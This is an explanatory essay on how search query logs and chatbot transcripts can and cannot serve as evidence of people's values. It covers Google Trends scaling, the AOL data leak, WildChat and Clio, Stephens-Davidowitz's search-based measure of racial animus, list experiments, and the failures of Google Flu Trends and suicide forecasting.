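# Query logs and chat transcripts as evidence about human values

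## What do query logs and chat transcripts record, and how could they bear on values?

Search engines and chatbots keep records of what people type into them. Social scientists have studied search records since the 2000s for signs of what people fear, want and believe, and researchers have also studied chatbot conversations since ChatGPT was released in late 2022. These records are useful partly because people alone at a screen may type things they wouldn't tell an interviewer. AI developers are also interested in them because they want models to act in line with what people value and need evidence about what that is.

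An *interaction log* is a stored record of what users typed, clicked or received. The term covers *query logs*, which record searches sent to a search engine, and *chat transcripts*, which record what a person and a chatbot said to each other.

In 2006, AOL put some 20 million search queries online with a number in place of each user's name. *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749* (Barbaro and Zeller, 2006) describes how two New York Times reporters traced one number to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia, through her searches for local landscapers and for people who shared her surname. Her log also included "nicotine effects on the body," "hand tremors," "dry mouth" and "bipolar." She told the reporters that she looked up medical conditions for her friends, one of whom needed to quit smoking. The nicotine query could equally have come from a frightened smoker,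 a curious teenager, a nurse writing a leaflet, or someone looking for arguments against smoking, and a stranger reading Arnold's log would probably have concluded that she was ill and worried.

Suppose someone pastes a letter into a chatbot and types, "Make this complaint to my landlord firmer, but keep it polite." This request contains more information than the query because it includes the letter and an instruction about tone. The writer wants a better letter and prefers a polite one to a rude one. The writer may value courtesy as a standard of conduct, but may instead fear eviction, have noticed that polite letters get repairs done, or work for a housing charity and write such letters for other people.

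### What a search log holds, and what Google Trends shows of it

A search company's log typically holds the text of each query, the time, the results the user clicked and some identifier for the account or browser. Outsiders rarely see such logs. AOL released one but took it down within days and apologised, and the World Privacy Forum's *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006) alleged that the release was an unfair or deceptive practice. Most research on searches instead uses totals, mostly from Google Trends, a free website that charts how often people search for a term.

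Trends does not give counts. As Google explains in its help pages, it draws a sample of searches, divides the number for a term by all searches in the same place and period, and puts the result on a scale from 0 to 100. Google News Initiative's *Basics of Google Trends* adds how the scaling works: Google divides every point by the highest point in the comparison. In symbols, with *n* searches for the term out of *N* searches in all,

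index = 100 × (*n* ÷ *N*) ÷ (the largest value of *n* ÷ *N* in the comparison).

Take two regions:

| Region | Searches for the term | All searches | Share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1 million | 0.10% | 100 |
| B | 5,000 | 10 million | 0.05% | 50 |

Region B has five times as many searches for the term as region A but half the score, because the score is based on the term's share of all searches in each region. Without that adjustment, the most populous places would always come first. But a region's score can change even when its own searches don't. If a region C is added, with 2,000 searches for the term out of 1 million, C scores 100, A drops to 50 and B drops to 25. A's score can also fall over time without any loss of interest in the term. If people in A search for it as often next year but make twice as many searches overall, the term's share halves and a chart of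 A over time falls from 100 to 50.

Google also drops repeated searches by the same person within a short time before it draws the chart, so a person who looks up a symptom forty times in one night counts much like a person who looked once. It shows rare terms as 0, which means "too few to display," not "none." It leaves out searches that its AI features run in the background. It also adds random noise to protect privacy, which can produce spikes in rare terms that don't reflect real searches. Google warns that Trends "is not a scientific poll."

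The rescaling, at least, is becoming fixable. Google (2025) announced an interface for programmers that keeps a consistent scale across requests, whereas the website rescales each request and compares only five terms at a time. The interface covers about the last five years, and testers can apply for access to an early version.

Even perfectly accurate search totals would describe only places and periods. A researcher who sees many searches for a term in a region and concludes that the people searching for it hold the attitude being studied is making an *ecological inference*, which is a conclusion about individuals based on figures for areas or groups. This inference can be wrong when the areas differ in some other way.

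### Three routes to chat transcripts

No single public source of this kind exists for chatbot conversations. Researchers obtain them in three ways, and each affects who is in the data and what anyone can check.

The companies hold the largest samples and analyse them with a *classifier*, a program that assigns each message or conversation to a category. The classifier is now usually a language model. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations this way, when about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted the product. According to the United Nations University's summary, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, software removed personal information, no human read the messages, and the researchers could run only pre-approved queries that returned results for groups of at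 least 100 users. OpenAI now publishes such figures regularly. The October 2026 edition of its *Signals individual data* (2026) draws on messages from July 2024 to September 2026, all from accounts that individuals manage for themselves.

Anthropic's system, Clio, starts without a fixed list of categories. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Clio*, a model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The system then represents each summary as a list of numbers, with similar topics close together, and groups nearby summaries into clusters. It discards clusters drawn from too few accounts. A model then titles and describes each remaining cluster, and another pass deletes any that still contain private information. Analysts see the titles and descriptions, arranged from broad to narrow.

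In a test on 19,476 artificial transcripts whose topics were known in advance, Clio put 94% in the right category, against 5% for random guessing. This is strong evidence that Clio can identify topics, but it reveals little about motives. Tamkin and colleagues list among Clio's basic limits that it "cannot definitively determine user intentions" and has no record of what people do after the conversation ends. The rule against human reading also has an exception. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, authorised staff can trace results to accounts and read flagged conversations. Outsiders have to rely on the categories the company provides.

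*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) is a public dataset of about 1.04 million chatbot conversations from some 205,000 internet addresses, collected between April 2023 and May 2024. The researchers put two chatbots running on OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and demonstrations. Users could chat for free in exchange for agreeing to the collection and release of their conversations. Each record holds the full exchange, the time, the user's country and state, some browser details and a scrambled form of the internet address. Software removed names, phone numbers and similar details where it recognised them. An average exchange contains about 296 tokens (word fragments) from the user and 441 from the chatbot, so the chatbots wrote roughly 60% of the text.

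LMSYS-Chat-1M is similar in size. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), its million conversations come from a demo page for the chatbot Vicuna and from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models. The conversations involve 25 models and about 210,000 IP addresses, and the dataset includes little information about the users.

Both WildChat and LMSYS are limited by who chose to use them. WildChat required no account and did not impose the usual limits on use. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that this may have drawn people with lower incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who wanted to push the model towards explicit or prohibited content. *Trust No Bot* (2024) also warns that the set-up may have encouraged sensitive or disallowed requests. In LMSYS, Tamkin and colleagues found more conversations that openly test what a model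 can do. The best check so far is *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026), which compares WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. WildChat users resembled Copilot's heaviest users much more than its ordinary ones. Much of the traffic in the later, larger version of WildChat was hardly conversation, with huge numbers of prompts following an identical template for tasks such as translation.

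The remaining route is *data donation*, in which people export their own records and give them to researchers. European data protection law gives individuals a right to the data that companies hold about them. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, recruited 300 ChatGPT users who obtained their histories under that right, and paid them $5 for the data plus small sums for extras. The export includes every prompt and reply with its time and model, the user's ratings of replies, and uploaded files. The donors contributed 138,000 conversations and also filled in a survey, so researchers can compare what each person wrote in the chats with their survey answers.

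Karnam and colleagues put a lot of weight on another advantage of donation, which is that most donors wrote their messages years before they learned of the study. WildChat's users knew before they typed that strangers would read their conversations, and people who know they are being watched may behave differently. But the donated sample is tiny and selective. The study admitted only people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, just four of the 300 donors were 65 or older, and anyone with a history too embarrassing to share could decline.

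### Preferences, values and why AI developers want the logs

A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option above another, such as a polite letter above a rude one. A *value* is a lasting standard by which a person judges options, conduct or outcomes, such as courtesy, honesty or loyalty to friends. An *endorsed value* is one that the person still accepts after being shown it and thinking it over. People also act on standards they would reject if shown them. For example, a person may judge colleagues by their accents for years and be ashamed when someone points it out.

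A *stated preference* is one a person reports when asked, and a *revealed preference* is one an observer infers from the person's choices. Reports suffer from *social desirability bias*, the tendency to give survey answers that make one look good. Choices are less affected by this bias, but they need interpreting. Both kinds of evidence must also be checked for *validity*, the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to capture. A measure can be precise and repeatable but still lack validity, like a bathroom scale used to measure height.

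AI developers encounter both sorts of evidence. *Value elicitation* means finding out people's values by asking them, in surveys, interviews or structured deliberation. *Preference learning* means training an AI system on evidence of what people prefer. Asking is slow, and somebody has to write the questions. Logs accumulate automatically in enormous numbers, and they concern the situations in which the model will have to act. They are also cheap to process. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of running Clio on 100,000 conversations at $48.81.

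Developers already train models on chat transcripts. Zhao and colleagues further trained Llama-2 7B, a small open model, on part of WildChat. The resulting model averaged 6.35 out of 10 on a standard test of chatbot answers, slightly above two comparable open chatbots (6.26 and 6.13) and well below GPT-3.5 (7.94). The raw logs were therefore useful for making a chatbot. But ChatGPT had written the answers in the training data and GPT-4 graded the test, so the higher score is no evidence that the model learned anything about what the users valued. Other work uses the users' side of the conversation. *WildFeedback* (2024), for instance, aligns models with *implicit feedback*, the signs of approval or disapproval that people give in ordinary use, such as a click, a rephrased request or a complaint.

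### From text to endorsed value

Learning a person's values from a log requires inferring their intent from the text, their preferences from that intent, their values from those preferences, and then which of those values they endorse. Each inference needs an assumption that the log does not supply.

Inferring intent from a text assumes that the words show why the person typed them, and that the person typed them on their own account. The second assumption is false for Arnold's medical searches. Researchers also have to trust the classifier. Hicke and Tomlinson based their classification on earlier prompts whose labels had been checked against human judgement. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.70 for the subject of a conversation and only 0.57 for the user's purpose. Two human annotators judging whether a conversation had completed the user's task agreed with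 each other on only 62% of the sample.

Knowing what someone intended does not show what they prefer, because a preference compares options. The tenant who asks for a polite letter has explicitly rejected a rude one, but most requests name no alternative. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain at two in the morning may prefer it to a doctor, or may have no doctor to call. To infer a preference from a request, one has to assume that the person had other options, knew about them and was free to take them. With chatbots, one must also assume that the wish came from the person. Karnam and colleagues found that in 18.3% of exchanges the donors were following a direction the model had proposed. Some of those suggestions were surely welcome, but requests in chat logs still partly reflect what the chatbot offered.

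A preference reflects a value only if it comes from a lasting standard, and a mood, a deadline or an employer's house style can produce the same message. Observing the same person on many occasions would help tell these apart, but public data rarely allow it. Karnam and colleagues found that nearly 95% of users in the enlarged WildChat have a single conversation. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual Copilot users changed their habits very little over six months, but habits can be stable for many reasons. A person who uses a chatbot every morning to tidy up emails may only have a routine. Stronger evidence of a value would be a person keeping to a standard when it puts them at a disadvantage, for example by insisting on an honest reference letter when a flattering one would work better.

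Endorsement is different because logs, however many, don't record it unless someone tells people what the logs seem to show about them and asks whether they accept it. The reporter who read Arnold part of her search history did a rough version of this. "Those are my searches," she said, and then corrected the obvious interpretation of them.

The chance of error also grows with each inference. If, for example, each of the four inferences is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all four are right about 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

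A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of one that cannot be measured directly. It can work for averages even when many of the individual readings would be wrong. *The cost of racial animus on a black candidate* (Stephens-Davidowitz, 2014) compared American states by the share of their Google searches that included the word "God." That share accounted for 65% of the variation between states in how many residents believe in God, although the top related search was for *God of War*, a video game. Searches for the game distort the comparison little if they are spread fairly evenly across the states, but they would make a guess about any one searcher much less reliable.

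Searches for "God" can serve as a proxy for belief because trustworthy survey answers about belief were already available to check them against. Surveys can't provide that check on subjects people hide from them, so Stephens-Davidowitz, who wanted to measure racial animus, had to compare searches with votes.

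## Do people reveal to a search engine what they hide from a survey?

Where official records exist, researchers can check survey answers against them. In one survey of University of Maryland graduates, fewer than 2% said they had finished with a grade point average below 2.5, when about 11% had, and about 44% said they had given money to the university in the past year, when about 28% had. Stephens-Davidowitz (2017), in *Everybody lies*, uses these figures to argue that people who mislead pollsters are more candid with Google, and calls searches a "digital truth serum." People usually search alone, with nobody asking them questions.

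Comparing pornography searches with survey answers gives weaker evidence than it seems to that people reveal to a search engine what they hide from a survey. The word "porn" appears in more American searches than "weather," but only about 20% of Americans tell the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, that they have watched a pornographic film in the past year. The first figure is a number of searches and the second is a share of people, and a fifth of the population can make a great many searches. Stephens-Davidowitz's 2014 study of racial animus, which compares searches with votes, is a much better test.

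### The racially charged search rate

His measure, the racially charged search rate, was the share of an area's searches from 2004 to 2007 that contained the n-word (ending in "-er") or its plural. Americans typed the word about as often as "Lakers" or "Daily Show." He used only the most obvious word so that he could not try dozens of terms and keep whichever gave the best result. He stopped at 2007 because Barack Obama's candidacy prompted such searches. About 5% of searches with the slur also included "Obama" in 2008, compared with almost none in 2007.

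The slur was too rare for Google Trends to display in most media markets (the regions the television industry divides the country into). Stephens-Davidowitz worked around this by using the word "weather," which is common enough to show up almost everywhere. He downloaded figures for searches containing "weather" and for searches containing either "weather" or the slur, corrected for Google's rescaling, and subtracted the first from the second. Trends draws a fresh sample each time, so he repeated the downloads 5,000 times and averaged the results. This gave him rates for 196 of the 210 markets, covering more than 99% of voters.

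The rate was highest in West Virginia and also high in upstate New York, western Pennsylvania, eastern Ohio and southern Mississippi. On an index with West Virginia at 100, Pennsylvania scored 85, Michigan 78, Georgia 69 and Utah, the lowest, 30. The main divide was therefore between east and west, although most people would have guessed north and south.

### Why a noisy term can still work

To show that search rates can track real differences between places, Stephens-Davidowitz compared five innocuous terms with figures that other sources had already established for each state:

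| Search term | Compared with | Variation between states explained |
|---|---|---|
| God | Residents who believe in God | 65% |
| Gun | Residents who own a gun | 62% |
| African American(s) | Black residents | 78% |
| Hispanic | Hispanic residents | 61% |
| Jewish | Jewish residents | 86% |

The top search related to "gun" was for *The Smoking Gun*, a website that publishes crime documents, just as the top one for "God" was for a video game. Some simple algebra explains why this does so little damage. Suppose that a share *m* of an area's residents own guns, that owners include "gun" in a fraction *q* of their searches, and that everyone else does so in a smaller fraction *r*. If both groups search equally often overall, then

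search rate = *r* + (*q* − *r*) × *m*.

Suppose the search rate for "gun" is 0.3% among gun owners (*q*) and 0.1% among everyone else (*r*). An area where 20% of people own guns then has a search rate of 0.14%, and an area where 60% do has a rate of 0.22%. More than half of the "gun" searches in the first area come from people without guns, but the area with more gun owners still has the higher search rate.

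This depends on *q* and *r* being roughly the same everywhere. Adding up millions of searches removes chance fluctuations but not local habits. If *The Smoking Gun* were especially popular in Ohio, searches for it would make Ohio appear to have more gun owners than it does. Local habits that are unrelated to the outcome under study make the relationship look weaker than it is, while those that are correlated with the outcome can make a relationship appear where none exists.

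For the slur, there was no trusted figure to compare with the search rate. The closest was the percentage of white people in each state who said in the General Social Survey that they would support a law against interracial marriage. Its correlation with the search rate was 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of the mismatch comes from the survey's small samples in some states. Wyoming looked very prejudiced on the survey measure because two of the eight white residents who answered the question supported such a law.

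### From searches to votes

John Kerry, who is white, ran for president as the Democratic candidate in 2004, and Obama ran in 2008. PRI (2013) picks out a pair of cities from the study. Kerry won about half the vote in both Denver, Colorado, and Wheeling, West Virginia, but Wheeling had the seventh-highest rate of racially charged searches in the country and Denver the fourth-lowest. If animus cost Obama votes, Obama should have gained less on Kerry in places like Wheeling. Stephens-Davidowitz tested this across all 196 markets with the equation

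Obama's share in 2008 − Kerry's share in 2004 = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × (search rate) + controls + noise.

Here *β*₀ is the national swing to the Democrats and *β*₁ is the change in Obama's relative performance when the search rate rises by one standard deviation, a typical difference between markets. With controls only for unemployment and the candidates' home states, *β*₁ was −1.5 percentage points. It was the same when he compared markets only with others in the same part of the country, and it shrank to −1.3 when he also controlled for age, education, race, veterans and subscriptions to gun magazines. Regional and demographic differences like these therefore explain little of the pattern.

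He then added the search rates for "African American," for the spelling of the slur that ends in "-a," and for a common swear word, as proxies for reasons to type the slur that have nothing to do with animus. If such reasons had produced the result, *β*₁ should have moved towards zero. It moved further from zero, to −1.8, as one would expect if those reasons had only been obscuring the result.

The average market's search rate was 2.34 standard deviations above the lowest, in Laredo, Texas. Multiplying 2.34 by 1.776, the unrounded coefficient, gives the headline estimate, a loss of 4.2 points of the national vote in 2008. The same calculation for 2012 gives 4.0 points. With other sets of controls, the estimates run from 3.1 to 5.0 points for 2008 and from 3.2 to 6.0 for 2012. All of these estimates assume that animus lost Obama no votes in Laredo.

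The evidence suggests that these areas were not simply turning against Democrats. Democratic House candidates did not lose significant ground there between 2004 and 2008. In exit polls, the search rate predicted the change in support among white voters but not among Black voters. In February 2008, polls in all 50 states matched Obama and Hillary Clinton separately against the Republican John McCain, and Obama did worse than Clinton among white voters where the search rate was high. The search rate also did not predict any change in Obama's vote between 2008 and 2012. A continuing drift to the Republicans would have produced a further fall, and a fluke in 2008 would have produced a rebound.

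I find these last tests more persuasive than the long list of controls, because each test could easily have had the opposite result.

### How much did surveys miss?

Stephens-Davidowitz estimates that Obama's vote loss from racial animus was 1.5 to 3 times as large as survey-based estimates. In his cleanest comparison, he keeps the same voting equation but replaces search rates with General Social Survey answers. The estimated loss for 2008 then falls to between 2.0 and 2.8 percentage points, and to about half a point when he compares states only with others in the same part of the country. The survey answers mostly separate a few Southern states from the rest, while search rates also show differences among places elsewhere.

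His figures also imply that about 9% of the white voters who would have backed a white Democrat in 2008 did not back Obama. In the General Social Survey, only about 3% of white respondents who reported voting for Kerry said they would not vote for a qualified Black candidate for president.

Other surveys came closer to the search estimate. John Sides, a political scientist writing in The American Prospect about an early version of the study, pointed to two survey-based estimates of 5 points. One came from Josh Pasek's team, for whose work Stephens-Davidowitz lists 2.7. Sides argued that many people will admit prejudice to an interviewer, and that the size of the effect depends heavily on what the real election is compared with. Stephens-Davidowitz compared it with one in which every market was like the least prejudiced market. Another study that Sides cites considered different candidates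 instead, and suggests that John Edwards would have done about 3 points better than Obama and Clinton only half a point better. The "1.5 to 3 times" figure comes from a comparison with particular surveys, so it is not a general rate at which people lie about race.

Tyler Cowen raised a different problem in Marginal Revolution's *Did “race” cost Obama many votes?* (2011), asking what one would search for to find the places where race had *helped* Obama. Few searches for a slur don't necessarily indicate enthusiasm for a Black president. To answer Cowen's question, Stephens-Davidowitz had to use exit polls instead of search data. He calculated that higher turnout and support among Black voters added about 1.2 points. He also found little sign that many white voters had switched to Obama because of race.

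### Does the slur measure animus?

People search for slurs for many reasons. About a quarter of searches with this one also included "jokes" and led to sites that mock Black Americans. Stephens-Davidowitz counts these searches as evidence of animus because psychologists have long treated sharing such jokes out of the target's hearing as an early stage of prejudice. Rap lyrics nearly always use the "-a" spelling, which Google counts separately. Only about 5% of searches for the slur included "lyrics," and the most common of these were for racist country songs.

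Curiosity is harder to rule out, because "the word" followed by the slur was among the top related searches, and some people who typed it presumably wanted to know about its history. When Shankar Vedantam suggested curiosity as an explanation in a 2017 Hidden Brain radio interview, *What Our Google Searches Reveal About Who We Really Are*, Stephens-Davidowitz replied that the racism data are meaningful because they correlate with voting.

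That reply is good but a little circular. The study uses the search rate to explain votes, and the reply uses votes to show that the search rate measures animus. Anything else that was common in the same places and turned white voters against Obama, but not against Clinton or Edwards, would pass the same test. Stephens-Davidowitz concedes, for example, that the rate may partly reflect other racial attitudes, such as prejudice that people don't recognise in themselves. The correlation with answers about interracial marriage helps because it doesn't depend on votes. On balance, the evidence strongly supports a link with racial attitudes of some kind, but supports the narrower label "animus" less firmly.

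Search data are also weak evidence of the values people endorse. Someone may laugh at a racist joke and sincerely believe that racism is wrong. The totals don't show that the people who searched were the same people who withheld their votes, which is the usual problem with ecological inference, where individual behavior is inferred from group data.

### Later uses of the measure

Researchers have since used the search rate as a measure of racism in each area. In *Association between an Internet-Based Measure of Area Racism and Black Mortality* (2015), Chae, Clouston and colleagues, including Stephens-Davidowitz, compared it with death records from 2004 to 2009 in the same 196 markets. Where the search rate was one standard deviation higher, the Black death rate was 8.2% higher, which they estimated was equivalent to more than 30,000 deaths a year. The difference fell to 5.7% after they adjusted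 for the make-up of each area's population and the economic position of its Black residents, and to 3.6% in a model that controlled for the white death rate.

The 3.6% deserves more attention than the 30,000 deaths, which correspond to the least adjusted figure. Controlling for white deaths accounts for polluted air, poor hospitals and anything else that harms everyone in an area, but not for things that harm mainly Black residents for reasons other than local hostility, such as a dangerous industry in which many of them work. The voting study could also use Clinton and Edwards as comparisons, but this study had no equivalent.

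In Big Think's interview *Do Your Google Searches Reveal the Real You?*, Stephens-Davidowitz says data journalists found that racist searches were the best single predictor of where Donald Trump did well in the 2016 Republican primary. PsyPost describes research that related searches for a slur to searches about disease, using data from 2008 to 2012. That period includes searches prompted by Obama's candidacy, which Stephens-Davidowitz had deliberately excluded. Including them probably matters little for comparisons between states, because states' search rates before and after the start of 2008 have a correlation of 0.94, but it would matter a great deal for tracking racism over time.

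### Surveys that hide the individual's answer

One way survey researchers deal with embarrassment is the *list experiment*, in which respondents say how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. The researcher divides respondents at random into two groups and adds one sensitive statement to the second group's list. If the first group averages 2.0 true statements and the second 2.3, the sensitive statement is true of about 30% of people. Nobody can tell whether it is true of a particular person, unless that person is in the second group and reports that none or all of the statements are true.

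In *The Size of the LGBT Population and the Magnitude of Antigay Sentiment*, Coffman, Coffman and Ericson (2017) showed one group four harmless statements, such as one about playing video games as a child, and then asked the sensitive question directly. A second group saw the same four statements and the sensitive one in a single list. The difference between the groups measures how much people hide when asked outright. The main experiment had 2,516 participants, all recruited online in November 2012.

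| Answer | Asked directly | Estimated from the list | Change in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not heterosexual | 11.3% | 18.6% | +7.3 (3.6) |
| Has had a same-sex sexual experience | 17.2% | 27.4% | +10.1 (3.8) |
| Attracted to the same sex | 13.9% | 15.3% | +1.3 (3.6) |
| Not happy to have a lesbian, gay or bisexual manager | 16.2% | 27.0% | +10.8 (3.8) |
| Discrimination in hiring should not be illegal | 14.4% | 24.7% | +10.3 (3.3) |
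| Against legal recognition of same-sex marriage | 18.8% | 23.0% | +4.2 (3.2) |

The results for attraction and marriage are inconclusive because a change smaller than about twice its standard error could plausibly be due to chance. The other results suggest that people were hiding both their sexuality and their hostility to gay people, sometimes within the same group. Among Christians, the estimated share who were not heterosexual rose from 8% to 21%.

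These participants were already anonymous and sitting at their own computers, but they still weren't honest, which is a problem for the "truth serum" argument. Search engines must have some other advantage, probably that a searcher wants something. A person can deny an interest on a questionnaire without losing anything, but has to type it into Google to get any results. This would also explain why the advantage is limited to attitudes that lead people to look something up, and doesn't extend to attitudes like disliking having a gay manager.

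How much people hid also depended on who was answering and on the question. Opposition to same-sex marriage among Democrats rose from 10% when asked directly to 20% on the list, while the rise among Republicans, from 48% to 54%, could be chance. Stephens-Davidowitz had suspected something similar about race. In the General Social Survey, white people in more Democratic states admitted less prejudice, but the rate of racist searches in those states was no lower. Republicans hid more on the question about a gay manager, though, where the share who were unhappy rose from 35% to 67%.

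List experiments have weaknesses too. Coffman and colleagues tested eight harmless questions that people had no reason to lie about, and seven showed no significant difference. The eighth asked whether participants were born on an odd-numbered day, and the list method lowered the share saying yes by 11.3 points, as large a change as any in the table. That question used the same four harmless statements as the question about a manager. A repeat using those statements with a question about contact lenses found almost no change. A new sample in 2015 again showed about 10 points of hidden discomfort, this time with gay co-workers. The manager result is therefore probably real, but its exact size is not reliable.

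Hiding the answers also makes the estimates less precise. The standard error on the share who are not heterosexual is about four times as large with the list as with the direct question, so a researcher would need roughly 16 times as many people to get the same precision. Gaia and Baghal (2019), in *The Longitudinal Item Count Technique*, tried to improve on this in Britain by comparing the same people's counts across waves of a survey. Their version did better in some ways, but its estimates were not consistent.

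### How many men are gay?

Both methods have produced figures on sexual orientation. In the Hidden Brain interview, Stephens-Davidowitz said that about 2.5% to 3% of American men tell surveys they are mainly attracted to men, while about 5% of men's searches for pornography are for gay pornography. Coffman and colleagues found that the estimated share of men who were not heterosexual was 8% with direct questions and 15% with the list method. Both sets of figures suggest that direct questions miss nearly half of these men.

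The agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Coffman and colleagues' participants had a median age of 26 and leaned liberal, so the researchers themselves rely on the change between methods and not on the levels. They also counted everyone who was not heterosexual, including bisexual men. The search figure has a more basic problem, which is that 5% of searches need not come from 5% of men. If a share *p* of men are gay and each makes *k* times as many pornography searches as other men, then

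gay share of searches = *pk* ÷ (*pk* + 1 − *p*).

With *p* at 2.5% and *k* at 2, the result is 4.9%. So the surveys could be exactly right, with no one lying, if gay men search for pornography twice as often as straight men.

Comparing states avoids part of this problem. Surveys find many more gay men in California than in Mississippi, but the search share is only slightly higher in California. If *k* is the same in both states, it can't explain why the survey gap is so much larger than the search gap, and the natural conclusion is that more men in Mississippi are hiding that they are gay. But *k* may well be higher in Mississippi, where a man who can't date openly may rely more on pornography. Stephens-Davidowitz acknowledged in the interview that there is not really anything to check the sex data against. I think the state comparison is decent evidence that surveys undercount gay men in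 less tolerant places, but the 5% is a rough guess.

A subject that people hide from pollsters in one decade may be much easier to ask about in the next. In Gallup's annual poll, the share of Americans identifying as lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender rose from 3.4% in 2012 to about 7% in the 2023 edition, according to The New York Times' *More Visible L.G.B.T. People Isn’t a Curiosity or a Crisis* (2023). Some of the increase probably came from people who had been hiding their identity, and some may have come from people taking up an identity that fewer people used in 2012.

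### When a search count is the better measure

Search counts are most useful where people have a reason to lie in a survey. The amount of lying may also vary by place, as when people overstate their church attendance in a devout town or hide their racism in a liberal one, and a larger survey won't correct for that. Where people have no reason to lie, a survey is simpler, and researchers know how many people they asked.

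The search term also has to be specific, keep its meaning over time, and be chosen on the basis of a theory rather than by searching the data for a match. In *Assessing Spurious Correlations in Big Search Data* (2023), Richman and Roberts fed sets of random numbers into Google Correlate, a now-closed tool that looked for search terms whose popularity matched any figures a user supplied. Depending on how they generated the numbers, between 22% and 99% of the sets matched at least one real term with a correlation above 0.6. One set of random numbers for the American states had a correlation of 0.82 with searches for "jordan webb." The raw correlation between racist searches and Obama's losses was only about 0.5, and it is believable mainly because Stephens-Davidowitz used one obvious word rather than the best match out of millions.

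Even a well-chosen search term has to be checked against an outcome that someone else has recorded, such as votes. Google's attempt to track flu from searches went wrong, and people found out because doctors were also counting cases. Stephens-Davidowitz's work on parents has no such check. American parents who begin a search with "is my son" are much more likely to go on to "gifted" than those who begin with "is my daughter," and parents ask more often whether a daughter is overweight than whether a son is. He concludes that parents care more about their sons' minds and their daughters' looks. He may be right, and few parents would admit this to an interviewer, but a parent might also ask whether a daughter is overweight because a classmate has called her fat.

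## When do search counts fail to match what people do?

Economists have had some success with search counts, mainly because official figures on car sales, house sales and unemployment come out weeks after the events they describe, while Google can count searches as people make them. In *Predicting the Present with Google Trends*, Choi and Varian (2012), who both worked at Google, used searches to estimate car sales, claims for unemployment benefit and other economic figures before their release. Varian and Choi (2009) had explained the idea in a post of the same name. The official figure for March car sales appears in mid-April, but people who buy a car in March may well look at cars online in the first weeks of that month.

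The best way to test search counts is to see whether adding them makes a forecast more accurate. In a set of slides, Varian describes fitting a model of trend and season to house sales from 2004 to 2009, then forecasting 2010 one month at a time. The average error was 16% without search data and 12% with it. Adding searches for "file for unemployment" to an unemployment forecast cut the average error by 15%. These gains are modest, and searches don't always help. In *Nowcasting unemployment rate and new car sales in south-western Europe*, they improved unemployment estimates in Portugal, France and Italy but not in a fourth country, and did little to improve predictions of car sales.

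Unemployment is a favourable case for search counts because most people who look up how to file a claim are about to file one, and the government later counts those claims. Varian's forecasts also use past official figures, so an unusual month of searches distorts them less.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used only searches to estimate what share of Americans' doctor visits were for flu-like illness, a figure that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes with a delay. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that Google's estimate was more than double the CDC's (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014, *The Parable of Google Flu*). Lazer adds in his summary of the paper that Google overestimated that winter's peak by 130% and had been far too high for three years.

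One cause was *overfitting*, which means tuning a model so closely to past data that it picks up coincidences. Google's engineers had looked through 50 million search terms for those that best matched only 1,152 data points. Flu peaks in winter, as do many other things people search for. The engineers had to remove terms about high school basketball, whose season coincides with flu's, and less obvious coincidences probably stayed in. A model like this partly measures whether it is winter. The original model missed the swine flu pandemic of 2009, which began in spring.

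Google Flu Trends overestimated flu for years, and Lazer and colleagues think changes to the search engine are a likelier cause than news coverage, which many people blamed. In 2011 Google began suggesting additional searches, so a person who typed in a general question about flu might go on to search for flu treatments. In 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough, which may have led more of them to look up the difference between flu and a cold. Flu Trends would have counted the extra searches as extra illness. Healthy people also search for flu when they read alarming headlines about it, and Lazer and colleagues accept that this may have contributed in 2013, but one winter's headlines can't explain overestimates that lasted for years.

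Even CDC figures that were three weeks old predicted current flu better than Flu Trends did. But Lazer and colleagues got better results by combining the two, with regular recalibration, than by using either alone. So the searches contained information about flu, and Google's mistake was using them to replace the doctors' reports. Google revised the system in 2009 and 2013 and stopped publishing new estimates in 2015.

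### Suicide rates

People with flu do at least look up flu, but it is much less clear who searches for information about suicide. Several studies have reported that such searches rise and fall with suicide rates, and one American study found a correlation of 0.70. However, two unrelated series will often correlate if both rise over the years or peak in the same season.

In *Low validity of Google Trends for behavioral forecasting of national suicide rates*, Tran, Andel and colleagues (2017) removed these patterns before comparing searches with suicides in the United States, Germany, Austria and Switzerland. For each search term, they built a model that predicted each month's searches from earlier months. They applied the same model to the suicide rate and kept only the part of each series that the model did not predict. They checked whether unexpected changes in searches were correlated with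 unexpected changes in suicides up to three months earlier or later.

Half of the 1,043 correlations in the study were smaller than about 0.09, and 8.3% were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 5%. That small excess is hard to interpret because many of the tests overlap (older men are also part of the national total). The inconsistent directions of the correlations are a bigger problem. In the United States, more searches for "suicide prevention" preceded more suicides among older men, while more searches for "depression" mostly preceded fewer suicides. One search term had a correlation of +0.56 with suicides among older women three months later and −0.51 with suicides two months later. No plausible psychological process would produce that pattern. Searches for "suicide" had no significant relationship with American suicide rates.

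As Tran and colleagues point out, this sort of forecasting works only if most searchers are considering suicide and if searching is closely tied to acting. Neither is likely. They cite a British study in which 22.5% of young adults had looked online for content about suicide or self-harm, and another study in which most people who entered suicide-related queries went on to entertainment. About 35,000 Americans a year died by suicide in the period studied. Even if all of them had searched beforehand, other people's searches would have far outnumbered theirs.

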